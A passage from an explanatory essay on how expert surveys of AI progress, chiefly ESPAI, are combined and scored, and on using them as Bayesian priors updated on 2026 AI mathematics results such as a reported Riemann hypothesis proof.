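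Habits of caution are another possible source of shared error. Researchers may avoid putting a high probability on something that sounds dramatic, or may assume that a fast trend will slow down. In the 2023 ESPAI, 60% of respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half was faster. If the recent rate continued, everyone who expected their area to return to its long-run average would have forecast too little progress.

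If respondents share an average bias of $B$, the expected squared error of their mean forecast also includes $B^2$, and adding more respondents does not reduce that term. In the AI forecasts scored so far, most of the errors on benchmarks were in the same direction, which suggests that such a bias exists.

Grace and colleagues compared respondents from ESPAI's original venues with those from its added venues. For 35 of 38 milestones, the dates by which the two groups saw a 50% chance of success were within about seven months of each other. This agreement doesn't show that the dates are accurate, because both groups could be wrong for the same reasons.

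### How ESPAI combines its answers

ESPAI's headline dates come from a calculation with several steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. The organisers clean the answers. They drop those in which the chance that something has happened falls as time passes, which is impossible, and they enter "never" as 100 million years.
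3. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. This turns the pairs into a smooth curve showing the chance that the event will have happened by any given year.
4. For each year, they take the mean of all the curves.

The combined curve for HLMI, based on 1,714 sets of answers, reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Possibly no respondent gave either date.

The third step distorts some people's answers. Two numbers determine the shape of a gamma distribution, so it can match two of a respondent's pairs exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve fits two pairs and is far from the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that fit all three pairs, and the combined forecast hardly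 changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The fourth step, averaging the probabilities rather than the years, matters more. Averaging the years wouldn't work because a few people who answer "never" can outweigh everyone else. Among respondents asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

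Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but the mean can still differ greatly from the median. The table shows both for respondents who gave a probability for each period, before any curve fitting.

| Event | Period | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI | 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| Full automation of labour | 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
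| Full automation of labour | 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| Full automation of labour | 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The same survey answers can support either 2% or 12% as "the experts' probability" of full automation within 20 years. The 12% figure is the mean, which is higher because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities, while most gave very low ones.

Over longer periods the effect reverses. By 2500, most respondents' curves put full automation close to certain, but a substantial minority remain low and hold the mean down. This produces some strange dates in Adamczewski's comparison:

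| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's method, both questions together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116 for the 50% date for full automation, slightly later than in Adamczewski's table.)

Most of the change from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the two questions rather than from using the median, since Adamczewski found that changing the method while keeping the questions separate made little difference to the 50% dates. The median does bring the 80% date forward, to 2103, because it isn't affected by how far the most sceptical respondents are from everyone else. If Adamczewski had combined the questions but kept the mean, that date would have fallen somewhere between 2110 and 2843.

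Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here and chose it mainly for convenience. Taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities, which is not true of the mean. Weinstein-Raun (2024) notes in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the code is public, so readers who prefer another method can try it.

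### Mean, median or log-odds

A third method averages the logarithms of the forecasters' odds, then converts the result back into a probability. A probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The table compares the three methods for three forecasters, and only the lowest forecast changes from row to row.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Median | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
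| 2%, 10%, 60% | 24% | 10% | 13% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 0%, 10%, 60% | 23% | 10% | 0% |

When the first forecaster moves from 2% to 0.1%, that person now considers the event 20 times less likely, but the mean barely changes and the median stays the same. The forecast from averaging log-odds falls by more than half, and it drops to zero if that forecaster says 0%, whatever the others say.

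Averaging log-odds works well when extreme forecasts reflect real knowledge rather than overconfidence. For ESPAI, Adamczewski found the method unusable in its plain form, because in nearly every year many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Analysts can make it usable by first moving extreme answers inwards, but the result then depends heavily on how far they move them. Raising everything below 10% to 10% and lowering everything above 90% to 90% gives roughly the same result as the ordinary mean of probabilities. This means the ordinary mean treats a 0.1% forecast almost as if it were 10%. Adamczewski considers this quite extreme, since half of the respondents were asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

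The choice between mean and median can also determine whether opinion seems to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that ESPAI respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

When forecasts are less skewed, the choice between mean and median matters little. For ten runs of Alur and colleagues' system, the mean scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138, compared with 0.1182 for a single run. Readers of AI surveys should check whether the report gives both, because when the two are far apart, one number can't represent the answers well.

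### When to make the average more extreme

An average can be too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. In the earlier example of two independent believers, each one's evidence alone justified 67%, and the two together justified 80%. If two forecasters each have one of those pieces of evidence, both will forecast 67%, and the average will be 67% too.

"Extremizing" corrects for this caution by moving the combined forecast away from 50%. One common method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor $d$ greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to the power $d$. If $p$ is the combined forecast before the change and $q$ is the forecast after it, then

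$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}$$

In the example, the right factor is 2 if the evidence is completely separate and 1 if it is the same. Alur and colleagues used a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. It improved their system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1085, a bigger gain than they got from averaging ten runs. Part of that gain may come from correcting the AI's tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%. But the factor that would have worked best for superforecasters on the same questions was almost identical, at 1.72.

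Extremizing helps only if the average is usually on the right side of 50%. Moving the forecast from 70% to 81% improves the Brier score by about 0.055 if the event happens but worsens it by about 0.17 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 76% of the time.

There is little reason to expect extremizing, which moves a combined forecast further from 50%, to improve forecasts from AI surveys. Researchers draw on much of the same evidence, and extremizing would have made some of their past forecasts worse. In the XPT, experts gave a 21.4% chance to the MATH score that AI went on to achieve. Extremizing with a factor of 1.73 would have cut that to 9.5%, close to the superforecasters' 9.3%.

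### Disagreement and uncertainty

A combined forecast of 50% could come from a group in which everyone says 50%, or from one in which half say 0% and half say 100%. The first group agrees that the outcome is uncertain, while everyone in the second is certain and half of them are wrong.

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose one forecaster expects HLMI around 2035 and another around 2055, each with a standard deviation of five years. The variance of their combined forecast is the average of their own variances plus the variance between their central dates:

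$$25 + 100 = 125$$

The combined forecast centres on 2045 with a standard deviation of about 11 years. Most of that spread comes from disagreement between the two forecasters, who both think 2045 is an unlikely date. A reader who sees only the combined curve can't tell whether it reflects disagreement or the view of one very unsure person.

Adamczewski recommends publishing the range of individual views alongside the combined forecast. The combined forecast for HLMI and full automation together reaches 20% in 2048, but the middle half of individual probabilities for that year runs from 1% to 60%. Some of that range comes from the different question wordings rather than disagreement, but the combined 20% is still a poor guide to what a particular expert thinks.

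ESPAI's published charts also show a narrow band around the combined curve, and this band is easy to misread. It is a 95% confidence interval for the average view, showing how much the average might change if the organisers had heard from a different sample of similar researchers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average of 837 answers has a margin of error of only about two points. A band that covered 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

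Grace and colleagues explain that the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had responded, not because their predictions had converged. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves the width of the band but doesn't reduce an error they all share, so a very narrow band can be centred on a date that is wrong by decades.

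## How researchers' earlier survey forecasts turned out

Researchers can share an error for years before anyone notices. One way to find it is to take an old survey and check what happened. The first ESPAI, in 2016, is now old enough for this. Its 352 respondents forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Scoring such a list takes four steps:

1. List every milestone with its original wording before looking up any results. A list of the ones people remember will favour either the hits or the misses.
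2. Decide what counts as reaching each milestone, preferably with several judges, and record the year.
3. Compare the results with the stated probabilities. The dates for a 50% chance aren't enough, because a 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The dates for 10% and 90% are more informative.
4. Look for errors in one direction, and be careful with milestones whose dates are still ahead. In 2023, a forecast of 2026 could already have proved too late, but it couldn't yet have proved too early.

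### The 2016 forecasts

The writer Scott Alexander graded the list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023 and judged the researchers "just right". They had expected six milestones too late and six too early, and most of the errors were small. The table shows some of the 2016 forecasts and the 2022 answers to the same questions.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
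| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | mid-2020 | 2025 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Yes, in 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Yes, in 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
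| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | No |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | No |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | No |

Alexander admits these gradings are subjective. Three judges agreed that the program Pluribus had met the poker milestone by beating strong players, including a World Series champion. A stricter judge could object that it never had to win a large tournament. Alexander also lists translation at the level of a fluent amateur as not yet reached, though people who had used 2023's chatbots might dispute that.

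"Just right" is also an average of two different patterns. Nine milestones had a median date before 2023. AI reached only one of them, poker, by its date, whereas with well-calibrated forecasts it would have reached four or five. It reached three more within about a year and had not reached the other five by June 2023. Another 15 milestones had a median date of 2026, and AI had already reached six of those by then. So researchers were, if anything, a little too optimistic about the first few years and perhaps too pessimistic about the next few.

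The forecast dates for those 15 milestones all fall by the end of 2026, and if AI has met two more since 2023, it has met over half of them. It has probably met more than two, since the list includes reading a passage aloud in a voice that people can't tell from a human's. A new grading would therefore probably show that, as a group, these milestones came sooner than researchers expected.

Alexander was also impressed that only one result, Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' stated range. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because most of the milestones still had years to go.

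Patrick Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21 and concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. A reader objected that saying 50% every time would score 0.25, so they had done only slightly better than someone who knew nothing. Levermore replied that the respondents had to give forecasts at 10%, 50% and 90%, and that assigning those three probabilities at random would have scored about 0.36.

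The comparison with 0.25 is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a survey, because that person could instead assign 50% to every event. By that standard, the 2016 forecasts were modestly informative. A perfectly calibrated survey with equal numbers of 10%, 50% and 90% forecasts would score about 0.14.

Levermore also tested whether the forecasts tended to be too early or too late. Making every forecast later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and making every forecast earlier by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. So as of 2023, the 2016 survey gave no reason to move researchers' dates earlier or later.

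### The 2022 forecasts

The next round of forecasts was much less accurate. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts put the same questions to 738 researchers, about 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. The median respondent expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019, and to write simple Python algorithms in 2025, though it had already done so in 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey ended, is a better test. The judges thought it met five milestones that AI had not reached before. The median forecasts had put those five between four and ten years away.

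Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that came later. The direction of that result means little, because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. A stronger finding is that eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever come that early. However, some of the eight had happened before the survey, and ChatGPT accounts for most of the others, so this was closer to one big surprise than to eight separate ones.

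Respondents' errors about past events may be more useful to readers than their errors about future ones, because many respondents evidently didn't know what AI could already do outside their own area. It helps to check whether AI has already reached a milestone before using a survey's date for it.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Nobody can grade the forecasts of HLMI yet, but we can compare them with one another. The table shows the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, according to each survey's combined forecast.

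| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This counts against the 2022 forecast because the later respondents answered the same question with more evidence. If they were right, the 2022 date was 13 years too late. They may instead have overreacted to ChatGPT. Even then, at least one of the two dates will be wrong by six and a half years or more, whenever HLMI arrives.

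The change in dates makes the change in opinion look much more dramatic than it was, though. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 but didn't reach 80% until 2110, so the probability was rising slowly between those dates. Interpolating suggests that the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a chance of perhaps 60% or a little more by 2060, compared with 50% in the 2022 survey, which is still a substantial revision.

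### Revisions that someone could have predicted

People who watch forecasts of human-level AI get earlier sometimes argue that the forecasters should have seen this coming. The argument rests on a rule of probability. Let $N$ be some piece of news that may arrive next year. A consistent forecaster's probability today is the average of what it would be with and without the news:

$$p_{\text{today}} = P(N)\,p_{N} + P(\text{not } N)\,p_{\text{not } N}$$

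Forecasters who expect their estimate to rise or fall, on average, should revise it now. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2035, but also sees a 60% chance that next year's models will be impressive enough to raise that estimate to 30%, and expects it to fall to 15% otherwise. The weighted average of the two later estimates is 24%, so the researcher should say 24% now.

The rule applies to probabilities and not directly to dates. In an old joke, fusion power is 30 years away and always will be. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is much the same idea applied to AI. A forecast date can keep moving back like this without any inconsistency. Someone who gives an event a steady 2.3% chance each year will put the 50% date about 30 years ahead for as long as the event hasn't happened, so the date will move back by a year every year.

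Alexander found that the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The passage of time could justify some of that shift for milestones AI hadn't reached, but not the move in the poker date from 2019 to 2027, since a program had already met that milestone on time. Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible, whatever the current date. That would explain why the same kind of answer looked much better in 2016 than in 2022.

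Only new information, or a reassessment of old information, can explain why the HLMI date moved earlier, since time passing without success should, if anything, push the date back. Some of that information was available before the 2022 survey. According to Alexander, Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved much earlier in April 2022, when Google's PaLM model showed that larger training runs were still improving performance, and barely changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4. ESPAI's respondents, answering in summer 2022, still put HLMI in 2060. Their later revision was therefore partly predictable, at least to someone who trusted Metaculus.

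But Metaculus was an unsteady guide. Its forecasters had taken about 20 years off their date after GPT-3 and then added about 15 back for no obvious reason. ESPAI's own date for full automation of labour also changed direction, moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier. One large revision after one surprising product isn't enough to show a lasting bias. The revisions give a weak reason to expect the next HLMI date to be earlier too, and the forecasts with known outcomes are better evidence.

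### The 2024 survey and mathematics

In December 2024 AI Impacts ran a fourth round with 1,580 respondents. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" probably refers to the date of HLMI, in which case the forecast moved earlier again, as it did in 2023.

The survey's forecast for mathematics was out of date by the time it was published. Todd reports that the median forecast for AI solving a long-standing open problem was about 2054, then 29 years away, but AI did it in less than two years.

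The successes came quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how AI disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture in May, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. It also presents ten more results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* an AI solution to another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) add to the list two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and most recently the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. With this many results, the assessment of the forecast doesn't depend on how one judges any single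 proof.

The older surveys were wrong too. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, date AI's ability to do mathematical research to 2026 and say that models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. If that date is right, the first forecast was about 40 years too late and the second about 11.

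Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 was possible. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 5% chance within the first two years. An event with a 5% chance doesn't by itself prove that the forecasting was bad, but the errors on mathematics benchmarks were in the same direction, which makes this forecast look worse.

People outside AI research were surprised too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to a large set of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. One mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought that a result related to the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical computer scientists said it would be time to panic when AI solved Millennium problems, an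 example they chose because it seemed so remote.

Some forecasters did see it as less remote. In November 2024, weeks before the fourth ESPAI, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Their forecast had no deadline, so it doesn't show that they expected a solution soon. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Helping is easier than solving a problem alone, but the forecast suggests that many experts expected AI to contribute well before 2054.

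The reasons LEAP's respondents gave help explain the miss. Respondents with low forecasts thought such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs and AI could only apply known techniques. Those with high forecasts pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that people can check it.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his, borrowed from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This suggests that the first group overlooked how much a system can achieve with known techniques when it knows nearly all of them and can try them in unlikely places. Sauer still called the solutions deeply creative, so the line between technique and insight may have been less clear than the sceptics assumed.

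### The wrong order

Researchers got the relative timing of milestones wrong, as well as the dates. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2046, 20 years before it could prove theorems for top journals. The gap shrank to five years in the 2022 survey but stayed large for harder mathematics. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that researchers in the 2023 round expected AI to be able to write a bestseller before 2030. That is more than two decades before the 2024 round's date for solving a long-standing open problem.

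Researchers had expected an AI novel to make the bestseller list two decades before AI reached the mathematics milestone. AI reached that milestone in 2026. An AI novel may have made the list by now, but none had done so two decades earlier. In fairness to the researchers, a bestseller depends on publishers and buyers as well as on the writing. The order was also hard to guess because developers can train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check, and no such check exists for a novel that a million people will want to read.

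Across the whole 2022 list, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach milestones and the actual order. The figure is rough because few milestones had outcomes at that point. Even so, it is a reason to be wary of plans that depend on AI reaching milestones in the order a survey predicted.

### Forecasts that came too early

Respondents in 2022 expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds before it managed any other task in the survey. It hadn't done so by June 2023, three years after the median date forecast in 2016. The 2016 forecasts were also too early for phone banking, the strategy game StarCraft and learning Atari games within 20 minutes of play. Some of these forecasts may have been wrong because nobody tried very hard at the task. A laboratory has much more to gain from a model that writes software than from one that plays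 Angry Birds well.

Physical tasks are a more important exception. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but no robot had done so two years after that date. By 2022, the median forecast had moved to 2027. The forecast for beating the best humans in a 5-kilometre race moved from 2026 to 2032, and the forecast for assembling any Lego set moved from 2026 to 2027. These tasks need hardware as well as software, and they have no set of training examples as large as the text on the internet. Moving all the 2016 forecasts earlier would have made these less accurate.

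### How much to correct a survey date

The table compares how long researchers expected to wait with how long it took.

| Milestone | Survey | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high school history essay | 2016 | 7 years | 7 years |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2016 | 50 years | about 10 years |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 10 years | 3 months |
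| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2024 | 29 years | under 2 years |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2016 | 5.5 years | more than 6.5 years |

No single correction factor fits all of these forecasts. The mathematics result would justify dividing the expected wait by about 15, but people single it out because the miss was so large, so it would be absurd to apply that factor to every survey forecast.

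Alexander argued in 2023 that readers should not correct survey forecasts for bias, because respondents have already thought about their biases and readers who adjust the result replace hundreds of informed guesses with one of their own. Readers also tend to notice only the bias that suits them. This argument was strong when the known errors were balanced between too early and too late, but it is weaker now because the dates researchers predicted for mathematics and for most of the benchmarks with known results have since proved far too late.

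Forecast dates for tasks that AI can do entirely on a computer, and whose results are easy to check, should be moved earlier. Halving the researchers' expected wait is a reasonable rough adjustment. It would have been right for simple programming but much too small for mathematics. It would have been wrong for the history essay, so the corrected date should have a wide range around it. For physical tasks, the record up to 2023 gives no reason to move the dates earlier.

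The forecast date for HLMI needs a smaller correction than the mathematics forecast would suggest, because HLMI covers every task and its date therefore depends on the last one to be automated. An AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis removes one reason to expect a long wait, but HLMI also requires machines that can do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

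## Turning a survey result into a starting probability and updating it

Even a corrected date for HLMI is a forecast from 2023, and a reader who needs a probability today has to allow for what has happened since. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, does this with odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is a claim, such as "HLMI will arrive by 2047", and $E$ is a piece of evidence. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the ratio is 2 and the odds double.

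The formula can't be used without starting odds, so anyone who draws a conclusion from the news has assumed some, even if they don't state them. We can often work them out. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 because AI has just proved a famous theorem, and agrees that the proof was 1.5 times as likely if HLMI is that close as if it isn't. Odds of 9 to 1 divided by 1.5 are 6 to 1, so this person must have started at about 86%. The theorem added only about four percentage points, so the useful question is where the 86% came from.

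The starting probability matters most when the evidence is weak. Two people who start at 20% and 50% and then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 end up at 83% and 95%. If the ratio is only 1.2, they end up at 23% and 55%, no closer together than they began. Most readers of AI news are in the second situation, because their own evidence is far too weak to make up for a bad starting probability.

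### The candidates

The simplest starting point is to give every option the same chance, but the result depends on how one divides the options. With the same evidence about AI, "HLMI by 2047" gets 50% if the only other option is "no HLMI by 2047", but 25% if the other options are "from 2048 to 2100", "after 2100" and "never".

Laplace's rule of succession is a more careful way to start from ignorance. Laplace devised it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely at first. After $n$ failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$.

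*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to AGI, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field as a failed trial, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also has absurd consequences. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have seen a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten.

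How one divides the options causes trouble here too. If each trial is a day instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first year rises from 50% to 99.7%. The choice matters much less after decades without AGI. By 2020, the daily and yearly versions both gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% chance of success in the first year with something more sensible. If that chance is $1/X$, and $n$ years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is

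$$\frac{m}{n+m+X-1}$$

With Davidson's preferred setting for how fast to learn from failure, $X = 2$ gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value, $X = 300$, gives a probability of 4% by 2036.

Davidson took the value of $X$ from reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. They included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. Davidson thought these supported a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The choice of reference classes is a matter of judgement and affects the answer more than any other part of the method.

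Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by calendar time. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would take place before 2036, and the central estimate rose to 8% for research and 15% for computing power. The overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

Another option is to start from one's own hunch. This is quick, and it may be the best choice for someone with a good forecasting record. The serious drawback for most people is that their hunch already reflects the news they are about to update on. A person who has spent a week reading about AI proofs can't easily recall what they would have said the week before.

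The table compares these candidates on roughly the same quantity, the chance, as of the end of 2026, of human-level AI by 2047. The ESPAI figures are adjusted for the years since the survey, as explained below. Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, while HLMI also includes physical ones.

| Starting point | Chance by 2047 |
|---|---|
| Equal odds, two options | 50% |
| Equal odds, four options | 25% |
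| Laplace's rule, counting years from 1956 | 23% |
| Davidson's formula, first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Davidson's formula, first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 5% |
| Davidson's formula, first-year chance of 1 in 100 | 11% |
| ESPAI 2023, every task (HLMI) | 46% |
| ESPAI 2023, every occupation | 16% |
| One's own hunch | Anything |

Anyone can check the formulas, but they leave out nearly everything we know about AI. The calendar version would give the same answer if the field had made no progress since 1956. In 2022 Epoch AI wrote that the method's near-term estimates were too high because it ignored how far AI still was from AGI. The method also ignores the progress since then, so its estimates are now more likely to be too low.

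A survey adds that missing knowledge. ESPAI's respondents knew what systems could do in 2023, where they failed and how fast their own area was moving. Their answers were hunches too, but the survey collected 1,714 sets of them on HLMI, on known dates before the news that a reader now wants to take into account. The reader can therefore separate the starting point from the evidence, which is very hard to do with their own hunch. The survey may still be inaccurate, but it is a better place to start than the alternatives for someone who knows little about AI. A specialist with a record of good forecasts needs it less.

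### Three years without HLMI

The example in the rest of this section starts from ESPAI's 2023 forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The full figures from the newer 2024 edition are a better starting point for anyone who has them, but the steps are the same.

To work with other years we need a curve through those two points. The following one is an assumption, with $t$ as the number of years after 2023:

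$$\text{odds of HLMI within } t \text{ years} = \left(\frac{t}{24}\right)^{1.23}$$

It fits well. It gives 21% by 2031 and 83% by 2110, and Adamczewski found that the survey's own curve reaches 20% and 80% in those years.

The first step is to allow for the time that has passed. Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the part of the forecast that had HLMI arriving by the end of 2026 was wrong, and we can remove it. On the assumed curve that part is 7%. The chance of HLMI by 2047 becomes

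$$\frac{50\% - 7\%}{100\% - 7\%} = 46\%$$

The date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving moves from 2047 to 2050. The exact share hardly matters, since 5% or 9% instead of 7% would have given an answer of 47% or 45%.

Three years without HLMI is weak evidence against it, because the respondents didn't expect it that soon. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about a much longer period. In that framework, anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 did so mainly because, before research began, they would have expected it to take hundreds or thousands of years, not because decades of research had failed to produce it.

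### Correcting for forecasts that ran late

AI has mostly managed tasks done on a computer sooner than researchers forecast, which is a reason to shorten the waiting times in the survey. The correction should be smaller for HLMI, which includes physical work, but how much smaller is a guess. The table therefore shows results with the waiting times unchanged, cut by a quarter and cut by half.

We apply the cut to waits counted from 2023. Cutting them by a quarter shortens the median wait from 24 years to 18, which moves the median to 2041. But shortening the waits also puts more of the probability before 2027, 10% with a quarter cut and 15% with a half, and we have to remove that too. Removing it makes the medians three years later.

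| Waiting times | Median date | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the survey gives them | 2050 | 24% | 46% |
| Cut by a quarter | 2044 | 31% | 54% |
| Cut by half | 2038 | 41% | 65% |

The fact that HLMI hasn't arrived yet doesn't help much in choosing between the rows. The chance of that was 93% on the original curve and 85% on the one with waits cut by half, so it counts only slightly against the larger cut.

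The respondents may already have made part of the correction when they moved their HLMI date earlier after ChatGPT, in which case applying the full error of the older surveys to the 2023 one would correct for the same mistake twice. Some correction still seems right, because expert panels were still underestimating benchmark scores in 2025. A quarter is a reasonable middle case, but the evidence doesn't rule out either of the other two.

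### Updating on the Riemann proof

The last step is to add new evidence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

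Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports a proof that was certainly a surprise. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Under Bayes' rule, the size of the update depends on how much more surprising the proof would be if HLMI were far off than if it were near, not on how famous the result is.

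There are two reasons to think the difference is modest. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, so a system could excel at it and still be decades from being able to wire a house, another task on ESPAI's list. A human mathematician also took part, whereas ESPAI's milestone requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". On the other hand, HLMI would have to be able to do research mathematics, so if it arrives by 2047, AI must have become very good at mathematics by then.

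Suppose that in late 2024 the chance of such a proof within two years was 6% if HLMI will arrive by 2047 and 4% if it won't. These figures are assumptions, chosen to average about 5%, roughly the chance implied by the researchers' own forecast for mathematics that year. The likelihood ratio is 1.5. With waits cut by a quarter, the odds of HLMI by 2047 were 1.18 to 1, and

$$1.18 \times 1.5 = 1.77$$

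which is a probability of 64%. If the proof is equally likely whenever HLMI arrives before 2047, the median date moves from 2044 to about 2040.

Someone who thinks mathematics is closer to general intelligence than this might choose a ratio of 3, while someone who thinks it provides no evidence about other tasks would choose 1. The table shows the chance of HLMI by 2047 for each choice.

| Waiting times | Ratio of 1 (no update) | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
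|---|---|---|---|
| As the survey gives them | 46% | 56% | 72% |
| Cut by a quarter | 54% | 64% | 78% |
| Cut by half | 65% | 73% | 85% |

The answer ranges from 46% to 85%, and no one can say which cell is right. The two assumptions affect it about equally within the ranges shown.

The question wording matters more than either. If we start from ESPAI's forecast for the automation of every occupation, which reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, the same steps with the middle assumptions give a 28% chance by 2047 instead of 64%. Deciding which of the two questions to ask is therefore a better use of time than deliberating over the likelihood ratio.

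### Counting the same evidence twice

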